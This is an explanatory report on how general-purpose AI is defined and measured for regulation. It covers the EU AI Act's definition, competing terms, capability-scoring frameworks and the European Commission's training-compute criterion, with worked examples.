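# Defining general-purpose AI for safety research and regulation

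## What general-purpose AI is and why it needs a definition

General-purpose AI (GPAI) is artificial intelligence that can perform a wide range of tasks, or that developers can adapt to do so. A single GPAI program may summarise a contract, write computer code, translate a letter and describe a photograph. Narrow AI does one job or a few very similar ones. A chess program that can beat any human player, for example, may be unable to write a sentence about the game. Generality depends on the range of tasks a program can perform rather than how well it performs them, so even a mediocre chatbot is more general than an excellent chess program.

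The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places legal duties on companies that supply GPAI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is about GPAI, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the report. Yet people who use the term often disagree about what it covers, partly because it developed alongside several other terms with nearly the same meaning.

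### Models, systems and agents

An AI model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. Today's GPAI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units. Developers show the network examples rather than writing instructions for each task, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections (the "weights") when the network makes mistakes.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. Bengio and colleagues report that this occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It produces a base model, which has broad information but is not specialised for any particular task. In post-training, developers refine the base model. They may train it further on a chosen collection of data, such as radiological images, or reward good answers and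 penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning). Sometimes one company does the pre-training and another does the post-training. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication.

An AI system is one or more models plus whatever else makes them usable. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model that processes text, images and audio, and ChatGPT, a system in which OpenAI combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. A system may also include a filter that blocks harmful requests. An AI agent is a system that plans and acts over several steps towards a goal with little human oversight. Developers build one by adding scaffolding, which is software that gives a model a memory,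 a web browser or the use of a computer. The agent Manus, for instance, can search the web, write software and buy things online.

Official texts distinguish models from systems less clearly than this. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. Many texts define a model only by its place in a system, which is little help to a company that supplies a model and leaves the rest to its customers. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that everything else, including the interface, belongs to the system.

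### How the term arose

Few people used the term "general-purpose AI system" before 2021, and those who did meant anything from a machine with human-level abilities to a program that simulates medical treatments. The term became important because of a problem in drafting EU law. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed a law that sorted AI systems largely by their "intended purpose", the use that the provider has in mind. A system for scoring loan applicants or selecting CVs would count as high-risk and face strict requirements. This approach works when the provider knows what the product is for. According to the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, lawmakers then noticed that some AI systems have no intended purpose. For example, the same language model can sort CVs and write poems, even though its developer may not have planned either use.

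In its text of December 2022, the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, defined a general-purpose AI system as one that its provider intends to perform "generally applicable functions", such as image and speech recognition, question answering and translation. That wording would have covered a program that only recognises images. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, objected that it might even cover linear regression, a statistical method that fits a straight line to data. The European Parliament's narrower version of June 2023 covered systems that people can use in, and adapt to, a wide range of applications that the systems were not specifically designed for.

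Other names were spreading at the same time. Researchers at Stanford University introduced "foundation model" in August 2021 for a large model that developers train on broad data and use as the base for many applications. The Parliament borrowed the term and proposed separate duties for providers of such models. "Frontier AI" came into official use in 2023. In October of that year, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* applied it to highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day.

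OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) says its rapid spread caught European policymakers off guard. Negotiators agreed on a text in December 2023, and the AI Act came into force in August 2024. The Act made "general-purpose AI model" a legal category with its own duties, alongside the older system of risk classes. The term replaced "foundation model", which the Parliament had used.

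In September 2023, while the Act was still being negotiated, The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, reviewed 28 academic and policy definitions. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) report in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the definitions did not converge. The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) concludes that most of them conflate generative AI, foundation models and GPAI. The review predates the Act's legal definition of GPAI, so it cannot show whether the Act has since made usage more consistent. Documents from 2025 suggest that it has, but only partly.

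### GPAI and its neighbours

The glossary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* offers one consistent way to arrange the terms.

| Term | Meaning according to Bengio and colleagues | Place relative to GPAI |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Does one task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess | Outside |
| Foundation model | A GPAI model that developers can adapt to many later uses | Inside |
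| Frontier AI | Particularly capable GPAI, level with or ahead of today's most advanced | Inside |
| Generative AI | Creates new text, images or audio after learning patterns from existing data | Overlaps |

"Foundation model" is the closest term to "general-purpose AI" (GPAI). *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) describes the difference as one of emphasis, since "foundation" draws attention to a model's role in the supply chain as something others build on. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats the two terms as synonyms, while RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* puts only "most" foundation models in the AI Act's GPAI class. The terms are interchangeable for everyday purposes, but the difference matters to a developer who trained a model on broad data and got one that can do only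 a few things.

The term "generative AI" causes more trouble, because writers use it in conflicting ways. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Trilogues* (2023), a set of recommendations from a campaigning organisation, and the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) both count generative AI systems among general-purpose ones. The profile also warns that other documents use "generative AI" for roughly the whole class. Technically neither usage is right, because the two classes overlap but neither contains the other. Engineers have built image generators that are nothing like general-purpose models since at least 2014, and a foundation model that only sorts pictures into categories generates no content in the ordinary sense. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) similarly points out that foundation models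 in robotics have uses other than producing media.

Frontier AI is widely agreed to be the most capable part of GPAI, but there is disagreement about what qualifies a model as frontier. The UK government's definition compares a model with its contemporaries, other definitions depend on whether its abilities could be dangerous, and some laws set a threshold of training compute. Under a comparative definition, a model can also lose the label when stronger models appear, even though it is as general as before. The California report's examples from March 2025 included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0, and within a year both companies had released stronger successors. This is one reason to prefer "general purpose" in legislation. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues along these lines that "foundation" and "frontier" are shifting and contested terms of art, whereas "general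 purpose" describes what a model is useful for.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) sounds almost the same as general-purpose AI (GPAI) but usually means something far more demanding. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines AGI as matching the combined ability of large groups of top human experts, and ranks "human-competitive" and "expert-competitive" GPAI below it. Any AGI would also be GPAI. Whether the best current GPAI models are also AGI depends on the definition of AGI, which is very unsettled. Some researchers have applied the term to existing frontier models, while others doubt that anyone will ever build an AGI. A law that used the term would be subject to the same disagreement.

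### What the definition is for

A legal definition determines who has which obligations. The Future Society proposed light duties for the more than 400 providers of generative AI systems it counted in 2023, and heavier duties for the developers of the underlying GPAI models. It counted only about 18 of these developers, 10 of them at the cutting edge. The Future of Life Institute wanted the GPAI class to include generative systems, and every provider in that class to check its customers' identities and undergo third-party assessment. Together, the two documents imply that the wording of the definition could have decided whether a couple of dozen firms or several hundred faced the stricter rules.

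Companies also had trouble classifying their own systems. Uuk and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of European start-ups that used the draft EU definition. About 45% said that their systems were general-purpose, and another 13% could not tell. It seems unlikely that nearly half of the start-ups had built anything resembling GPT-3, so the figure probably reflects the draft's wording more than what the firms had built.

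The distinction between model and system matters for the same reason, since different companies often supply the two. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over how OpenAI had collected and processed the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, the model then behind the service. The authority allowed ChatGPT back after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that this remedy changed the system but did not remove any personal data already absorbed into the model. They also describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court held the developers responsible, rather than the supplier of the underlying model, because it found that components they had added had elicited the obscene output. Although neither dispute was about generality, a law that places duties on "providers of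 GPAI models" raises the same question of which company's product is at fault.

The US Congress used to leave agencies to interpret and update technical terms. But in 2024 the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended the doctrine under which courts deferred to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026) concludes that legislators now have to get definitions right in the statute itself, because a badly scoped definition carries through to enforcement.

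In research, a definition helps decide what people study. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* argues that terms and framings can influence how a technology develops, which policies reach the agenda and how enforceable a law is. A funder who announces a programme on frontier AI safety will presumably turn away work on small, old models, but there is little evidence of how much money moves for such reasons. The effect on which topics a report covers is easier to see. Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 International AI Safety Report to risks that arise at the frontier of GPAI, and so dropped bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition addressed. Research agendas such as the Singapore Consensus also draw a boundary between technical questions and policy.

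The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines GPAI very briefly, as AI models and systems "capable of performing a wide variety of tasks across different contexts". Its glossary omits the word "wide" and contrasts GPAI with AI "specialised for one specific function or domain". Neither version gives a minimum number of tasks, a standard of competence or a rule for deciding what counts as one task rather than two.

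This looseness does little harm in a scientific report that imposes no duties and makes no specific policy recommendations, because whether a model meets the definition has little effect on anyone. To include models that predict the structure of biological molecules, the report needed only a note under a table explaining why. The looseness is also useful, since the next edition can cover new kinds of model without changing the definition.

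A legal definition must let a company know, before it releases a model, whether the duties apply, and let a regulator that penalises the company show a court that they did. But precise definitions have drawbacks. Uuk and colleagues warn that developers could use a numerical threshold to escape scrutiny, and that any official list of tasks would need constant updating. The AI Act's definition is hardly more precise than the report's. It requires a model to show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks "competently". The European Commission has since added a rule of thumb based on training compute and type of output.

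## Measuring how general a model is

The most direct way to find out whether a model is general-purpose is to give it many different tasks and see how many it can do. In 2022, while the AI Act was still a draft, Nicolas Moës of The Future Society suggested making this the legal test. A European benchmarking institute would run a standard set of tests, and any system that scored above a certain percentage would count as general-purpose. Until those tests existed, a system would qualify if it could foreseeably carry out about ten or more tasks from an official EU list "without substantial modification". The EU adopted neither proposal.

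### Four approaches

Moës's ten-task rule is an example of what Uuk and colleagues call the quantity approach. They compared it conceptually with three others, based on performance, adaptability and emergence, but did not try any of the four on real systems.

Quantity is the number of distinct tasks a system can in principle perform, and a system passes if it reaches a set number on an agreed list. Existing lists vary greatly in size. O\*NET, a US database of occupations, has about 19,500 task statements, which it also groups into about 300 broader activities. BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, has 213 tasks, including one on finding legal chess moves. The main weakness of a simple count is that it ignores quality, so a rudimentary autocomplete program would get credit for report writing because it could in theory write a complex report, one suggested word at a time.

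The performance approach deals with the autocomplete program by measuring how well a system does each task. A system would pass by reaching a set score on benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed questions and scoring. Someone then has to choose the benchmarks and the passing scores. Uuk and colleagues note that many published benchmarks go unused and that some measure their targets in misleading ways. This approach still needs a list of tasks, so it also has most of the problems of the first approach.

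Adaptability is how easily a system can take on a new task. A face recognition program needs a picture as input, and its training limits what else it can recognise. A large language model can often do a new task from a description alone (zero-shot) or from a few examples (few-shot), and developers can also retrain it on new data (fine-tuning). Uuk and colleagues suggest treating good zero-shot or few-shot performance as a sign of generality. Their example is AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found prompts that let them use the rest of GPT-3's abilities. But some systems with no fixed purpose do not adapt in this way, so failing the test is only weak evidence that a system is not general-purpose. Uuk and colleagues also set no limit on how much adaptation is acceptable.

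Emergence is the appearance of new abilities as models grow. A model with one billion parameters may fail at a task that a model of the same design with 100 billion can do. A system would pass this test if it had shown such abilities or seemed likely to develop them. This is probably the least useful of the four as a legal test, because developers cannot reliably predict which abilities will emerge, and in 2023 most of the evidence came from language models. Uuk and colleagues accept that emergence is a good sign of generality when researchers observe it, and that its absence does not show a system is narrow.

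They recommend counting a system as general-purpose if it passes an agreed threshold on any one of the four approaches, though they say the approaches work best together. They don't set the thresholds. Taken literally, this rule would count the autocomplete program as general-purpose on quantity alone. The AI Act prevents that by requiring competence.

The paper took the finding that 45% of companies called their systems general-purpose from Liebl and Klein's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022). For that survey, AI associations and start-up centres questioned 113 start-ups and other AI developers in Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. The question about general purpose was answered by 112 of them, so the 45% is about 50 companies. The companies classified their own products, which ranged from specific applications to "generic solutions" and tools for building AI. A firm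 that sells the same defect-detection software to many industries might well call it general-purpose. The organisers were also openly critical of the draft Act, which is a reason for some caution about a figure that made the Act's reach look wide.

### What counts as one task

Suppose a model does nothing but translate between five languages. It performs one task if the official list has a single entry for translation, ten if each pair of languages is a task, and 20 if each direction is a separate task, so that French to English differs from English to French. Under Moës's rule, the model is narrow by the first count and general-purpose by the other two.

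Describing tasks coarsely can also make a general model look narrow. On the coarsest description, a language model that drafts contracts, fixes code and translates letters is only continuing a text.

Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, give the example of a translation model that qualifies as GPAI because it can also hold a conversation about other things. This suggests that they would not count each language pair as a separate task, though they give no rule. They do not require a model to cover more than one subject, however, since they also classify as GPAI a biology model that solves chemical synthesis equations and generates treatment plans.

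Existing lists do not settle what counts as one task. O\*NET has separate statements for "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them, which most people would call the same task. On average, about 65 of its task statements correspond to one of its broader activities. A threshold of ten is therefore about 0.05% of the task statements but more than 3% of the broader activities.

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, point out that the meanings of "task" and "wide range" depend on each other. A regulator can use a few large tasks or many small ones and get the same result, as long as it adjusts the threshold. A convention can therefore solve the counting problem, but someone has to set it before anyone starts counting, because a developer that can choose its own list of tasks can more or less determine the result.

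### Competence and fine-tuning

A count also needs a minimum level of performance. If the five-language model writes fluent French but barely intelligible Finnish, it is unclear whether Finnish should count.

Average accuracy is a poor standard for competence, because benchmarks vary in difficulty and in how many questions a model can get right by guessing. Burden and colleagues prefer a comparison with people, but the result depends on which people. Trained scientists will do much better than the general public on a test of scientific reasoning, so a model could count as competent compared with the public but not compared with scientists. The average human score can also mislead. If every person scores 50% on a test, a model that scores 40% is worse than everybody. If people's scores are instead spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the average is still 50%, but the same model beats about 40% of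 them.

Fine-tuning makes generality harder to measure. Suppose that a model fails a test of legal reasoning, then passes after a developer trains it on several thousand court judgments. Some proposed definitions cover systems that developers can adapt to a range of tasks, so the pass would count towards the original model's generality. Under Moës's phrase "without substantial modification", it probably would not. With enough data and money, developers could retrain almost any large neural network to do almost anything, so counting every possible adaptation would make the class enormous. But counting none would risk excluding base models, which other companies build on even though they often follow instructions badly before post-training.

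Burden and colleagues propose a reasonable compromise. Their procedure first excludes any model that cannot receive instructions for flexible tasks, but it counts a few worked examples as instructions. A base model that can learn a task from examples can therefore proceed to the tests. Evaluators can check this without retraining the model, and they can score a fine-tuned version as a separate model.

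### Scoring abilities instead of tasks

Because tasks are so hard to count, recent attempts to measure breadth mostly use a short list of abilities. The best known, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its ten domains of ability, each worth 10 points out of 100, come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of statistical work on human test results. Evaluators can mark the tests by hand. One test asks the model to recall the gist of a story, and another asks which of two musical notes is higher.

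| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

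GPT-4 scored zero in four of the ten domains, although almost anyone would call it a GPAI model. The scale shows how far a model is from human breadth, but it doesn't mark where a model stops being narrow. A regulator using it to identify GPAI would have to set the threshold below 27 to include GPT-4.

The equal weights have attracted criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on long-term memory storage. It would earn nine points for speed, but he doubts that a system unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly objects that adding up the domain scores lets a great strength in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. A geometric mean, by contrast, multiplies the scores together before taking a root, so it would give GPT-5 a total of zero because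 its memory score is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total could mislead, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

These scores are now badly out of date. In August 2026 the project's page, by Hendrycks and colleagues, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relies on the 2025 table. Meanwhile, models have improved very quickly on at least one kind of reasoning test, ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which were among the best models available in spring 2026, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6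 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

It seems very likely that Astra would score well above 57 on the ten domains, but it is hard to say by how much. The improvement on ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence of better long-term memory, where GPT-5 scored zero. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compared Astra's results with many proposed tests of general intelligence and found several proposed dimensions on which nobody had directly evaluated the model.

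### The Joint Research Centre's framework

Burden and colleagues wrote their framework for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, specifically to apply the AI Act's definition of a GPAI model. It does not represent the Commission's position. They start from a list of 14 abilities and keep the four that they consider most relevant:

- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
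- learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

To measure these, they recommend a method called ADeLe, which uses more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model follows written rubrics to rate how much of each ability a question demands. For instance, a question might demand difficult logic but very little attention. For each ability, evaluators then measure how often the model being tested succeeds at each level of demand, leaving out questions that demand more of another ability. The model's score for that ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. One advantage is that evaluators can replace old questions without changing the scale.

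The paper also proposes calibrating the levels against people, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a question at level 3. This would be expensive at the top of the scale, because evaluators would need to test about 100,000 people to confirm that only one in 100,000 can solve a problem. The paper therefore suggests testing people on easier questions and extrapolating.

The last step combines the four scores, either by averaging them or by requiring a pass in, for example, three of the four. Burden and colleagues tried different thresholds on 15 language models. Based on the averages they report, eight models pass a threshold of 3.0 or 3.5, four pass 4.0, and only OpenAI's o1 passes 4.5. They do not choose a threshold, but they write that about 4.0 fits regulatory expectations and includes models that people intuitively see as general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o's average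 is 3.90, so a strict threshold of 4.0 would exclude it. That threshold would also exclude the largest Llama model they tested (405 billion parameters, average 3.73) but admit a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on the output of a larger one (average 4.13).

GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 2.30, which meets none of these thresholds. This is a serious problem for the framework as a test of generality, because GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, could attempt roughly the same range of written tasks as GPT-4o but did them less well. The scores seem to measure capability more than breadth. All 15 models were language models, so the experiment separates strong language models from weak ones but doesn't show that the method can tell a GPAI model from a narrow one.

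The choice of average made little difference in this study, whereas it could move GPT-5 from 57 to zero on the AGI scale. This is probably because language models perform fairly evenly across the four chosen abilities, and the framework leaves out memory, vision and hearing. Other groups have chosen different abilities. Snyder, Goodman and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, divide general intelligence into ten faculties. *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* (Bortolaso, 2025) describes a set of indicators from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that includes creativity, social interaction and the manipulation of objects, each on a five-level scale. A list of abilities is much shorter than a list of tasks, but choosing what to include still requires judgement.

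### Why regulators rarely test directly

The problems with direct tests are probably a large part of why the European Commission uses its compute-based rule of thumb instead. In CORDIS's *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks*, a call for research proposals, the Commission says that assessing these models is a significant challenge.

Cost is one reason, though not a strong one for large developers. ARC Prize spent between about $17,000 and $50,000 on each run of GPT-6 Astra on a single benchmark. It also tested about 500 members of the public to establish a human baseline, at $115 for each 90-minute session. These sums are tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model, but a full set of tests would be a burden for a small company, or for a regulator that wanted to check hundreds of models itself.

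Benchmarks also go out of date quickly. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* classed several well-known tests as "legacy" evaluations, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. When the best models all score close to the maximum, a test can no longer rank them. This matters a lot for identifying the most capable models, but much less for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, because a minimum standard can work even if every strong model passes it, as long as narrow models fail.

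A more serious problem is that results depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% with a second harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations, and 96.7% with that harness even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for Sol that came from the first harness. If a law had set the threshold at 80%, Astra would have met it with the second harness but not with the first.

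Attaching legal consequences to test scores would also change developers' incentives. Developers usually want high scores, so the main worry is that they have trained their models on the test questions. A company that wanted to avoid the duties of a GPAI provider would prefer a low score, and could weaken its model for the test or supply a poor harness. Timing is also a problem, because developers can estimate training compute before they start but can't test a model until it exists.

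Direct tests would be more usable if regulators published the list of abilities, the threshold and the permitted tools in advance, and updated them on a fixed schedule. Burden and colleagues recommend using the same tools for every model, rewording questions to catch memorised answers, and controlling access to the tests to make it harder for developers to lower their models' scores on purpose. It would also make sense to judge whether a model is general-purpose by its best result under any permitted harness, since customers will presumably use whichever works best.

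A regulator could keep the compute rule as a proxy for most models and use tests only for disputed cases, which would limit the cost. But those are the cases where we know least about how well the existing methods work. Before relying on the Joint Research Centre's framework, for instance, a regulator would want to see its results for a translation model that can chat a little, or a coding model that can barely write a letter.

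## The European Union's test: training compute and type of output

The AI Act defines a GPAI model by what the model can do. To apply that definition, the European Commission first looks at how much computation the developer used in training and what type of output the model produces, which are easier to establish. It decided that a precise list of required tasks was not feasible. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on GPAI models, had also considered benchmarks. In its April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, the office judged them "too immature" to classify models reliably.

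A company that supplies a GPAI model in the EU must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A company based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Suppliers of free and open-source models are usually exempt from the documentation duties and the need for a representative, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary. Suppliers of the most capable models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, have further duties.

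### Article 3(63), clause by clause

The definition is one long sentence in Article 3(63) of the Act. It starts with "an AI model", a term the Act does not define. One of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles, adds only that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

The next clause mentions models "trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervision, a model learns from raw data, for instance by predicting the next word of a text, so nobody has to label the examples. The words "including where" introduce this clause, so it is an example, not a requirement, and a model that learned mainly through reinforcement learning could also qualify.

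The core of the definition requires "significant generality" and competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks". The Act quantifies neither. The Commission treats them as separate conditions and excludes any model that fails either one. But none of its examples is a model that meets only one condition, so it is hard to see what "significant generality" adds to the second condition.

The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so the classification is the same whether a company offers the model as a download, over the internet or inside its own chatbot, or supplies it indirectly through another firm. If an American developer sells a model to a Canadian firm, which builds it into an app and sells the app in Europe, the Commission would treat the American developer as the model's provider. If the developer had clearly ruled out distribution in the EU, the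 Canadian firm would be the provider instead.

The model must also be one that "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications". This requirement probably excludes few models, because businesses can build many products with almost any model that does many tasks.

Finally, models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" are exempt. This exception is narrower than it looks, because the Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market when the use is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A bank that trained its own large language model and used it to help decide on loans might therefore be a GPAI provider, even if nobody outside the bank had access to the model. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies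 against assuming that models they use only in-house are out of scope.

### The indicative criterion

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the rule of thumb, which the Commission calls an "indicative criterion". A model should count as GPAI if it meets both of these conditions:

- its training compute is greater than 10²³ FLOP (a one followed by 23 zeros)
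- it can generate language, images from text, or video from text

Language here means text or audio, and the Commission counts computer code as text and speech as audio.

The compute condition comes from recital 98 of the Act, under which a model with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), trained by self-supervision on "a large amount of data", should count as general and competent at a wide range of tasks. The recital does not define a large amount, so the Commission used compute instead, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. This replaces two thresholds with one, and developers can estimate compute fairly easily. The Commission chose 10²³ because that was roughly what developers typically used in 2025 to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data.

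For the second condition, the Commission argues that a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. It admits that image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but includes them because they can produce many kinds of picture and because recital 99 calls large generative models a typical example of GPAI. The argument for including these generators is weaker than the argument for language models, since someone could equally describe everything an image generator does as one task, drawing what the user asks for.

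### Why 10²² became 10²³

The April 2025 draft set the line ten times lower, at 10²² FLOP, and applied it to models that generate "text and/or images". The AI Office based this figure on four models that it did not name:

| Model in the draft | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | In the final guidelines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 1 billion | 3 × 10²¹ | No |
| Language model | 1.1 billion | 2 × 10²² | No |
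| Language model | 3.8 billion | 7.5 × 10²² | Yes |
| Image generator | 1 billion | 1.2 × 10²³ | Yes, at about 10²³ |

In the final version, the Commission dropped the two models with the least compute and added six others, all above 10²³. It explains in a footnote that non-commercial groups, such as universities and research non-profits, had trained the draft's low-compute examples purely for research, so it considered these examples unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. This reason does not fully account for the final list, which still includes the 3.8-billion-parameter model, well below the new threshold.

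A regulator can reasonably spare academic projects, but who trained a model doesn't affect how many tasks it can do. The tenfold increase in the compute threshold was therefore partly a decision about whom to regulate. It benefits a commercial developer whose model used 5 × 10²² FLOP as much as it benefits a university.

### How to estimate training compute

For many language models, a developer can estimate training compute with a short formula:

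C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (words or parts of words). The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, occur when the model makes its prediction. The other four occur when the training algorithm works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

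One of the European Commission's examples is the language model with 3.8 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

This is about a quarter below the threshold, so the criterion indicates that the model is not GPAI. Training the same model on about 4.4 trillion tokens would have put it over the threshold.

The formula works for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so multiplying by the total number would overstate their compute. Their developers can instead count the operations in one full training pass and multiply by the number of passes.

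A developer can also work from its hardware records:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the maximum number of operations that each chip can perform per second, and U is the share of that maximum that the chips achieved. The Commission applies this to the one-billion-parameter image generator, which took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. That is equivalent to 1,000 chips running for a little over eight days. Multiplying 200,000 hours by 3,600 gives 7.2 × 10⁸ chip-seconds. The Commission takes the maximum speed as 300 trillion operations per second and assumes that the chips achieved half of it:

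(7.2 × 10⁸) × (3 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP

The Commission rounds this to 10²³. The unrounded figure is just above the threshold, but it depends on the assumed 50% chip utilization. At 45%, the result would be 9.7 × 10²², just below the threshold. The AI Office's draft had assumed 56%. A developer normally knows how busy its own chips were, so it can estimate its compute more accurately. Even so, the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, whereas the draft had allowed approximations that changed the result by less than 5%. With a 30% margin, an estimate of 1.1 × 10²³ could mean a true figure anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.4 × 10²³.

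For an ordinary GPAI model, developers count only the computation that directly updates the model's parameters. They can leave out computation used to test the model, run failed experiments or generate artificial training data. The 10²⁵ threshold has different counting rules, and computation used to generate artificial training data usually counts towards it.

### The hard cases

The guidelines include ten worked examples. The easiest to classify is a language model trained on a broad range of text from the internet with 10²⁴ FLOP, which meets the criterion and is very likely GPAI. Another is a language model trained with 10²² FLOP that cannot do a wide range of tasks, so it fails on both compute and range of tasks. The other eight are specialised models, each trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold.

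| What the model does | Qualifying output, according to the Commission | Meets the criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes speech | Text | Yes |
| Reads text aloud | Speech | Yes |
| Increases the resolution of images | Images | Yes |
| Fills in damaged or missing parts of images | Images | Yes |
| Generates music from prompts that include lyrics | Speech, as sung lyrics | Yes |
| Generates sound effects | Speech of low quality | Yes |
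| Plays chess or video games | None | No |
| Models weather or physical systems | None | No |

The European Commission concludes that none of the eight is a GPAI model, provided that each can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. The criterion correctly excludes the chess and weather models but wrongly includes the other six. The Commission corrects this by looking at what those models can do.

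The two image examples appear to contain a mistake. The criterion covers models that generate images from text, but an upscaling model starts from another image. Read literally, the criterion already excludes the upscaler, so no correction is needed. The Commission's reasoning was probably carried over from the draft, in which any image output was enough. The outcome is the same either way, but a company reading the guidelines closely could be unsure what "text-to-image" covers.

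The Commission presumably chose these examples because they are difficult, so six wrong answers out of ten do not mean that the criterion is usually wrong. Most large language models resemble the first example. But the examples show that a developer can use a lot of compute on a single task, and that a model can produce language without being able to do much with it.

In its April 2025 draft, the AI Office suggested that a model trained only on code could fall outside the class, because coding was a narrow set of tasks. The final guidelines omit this example and define text to include code. A coding model above 10²³ FLOP now meets the criterion, and its provider has to decide for itself whether writing, testing and explaining software in dozens of programming languages is a narrow set of tasks.

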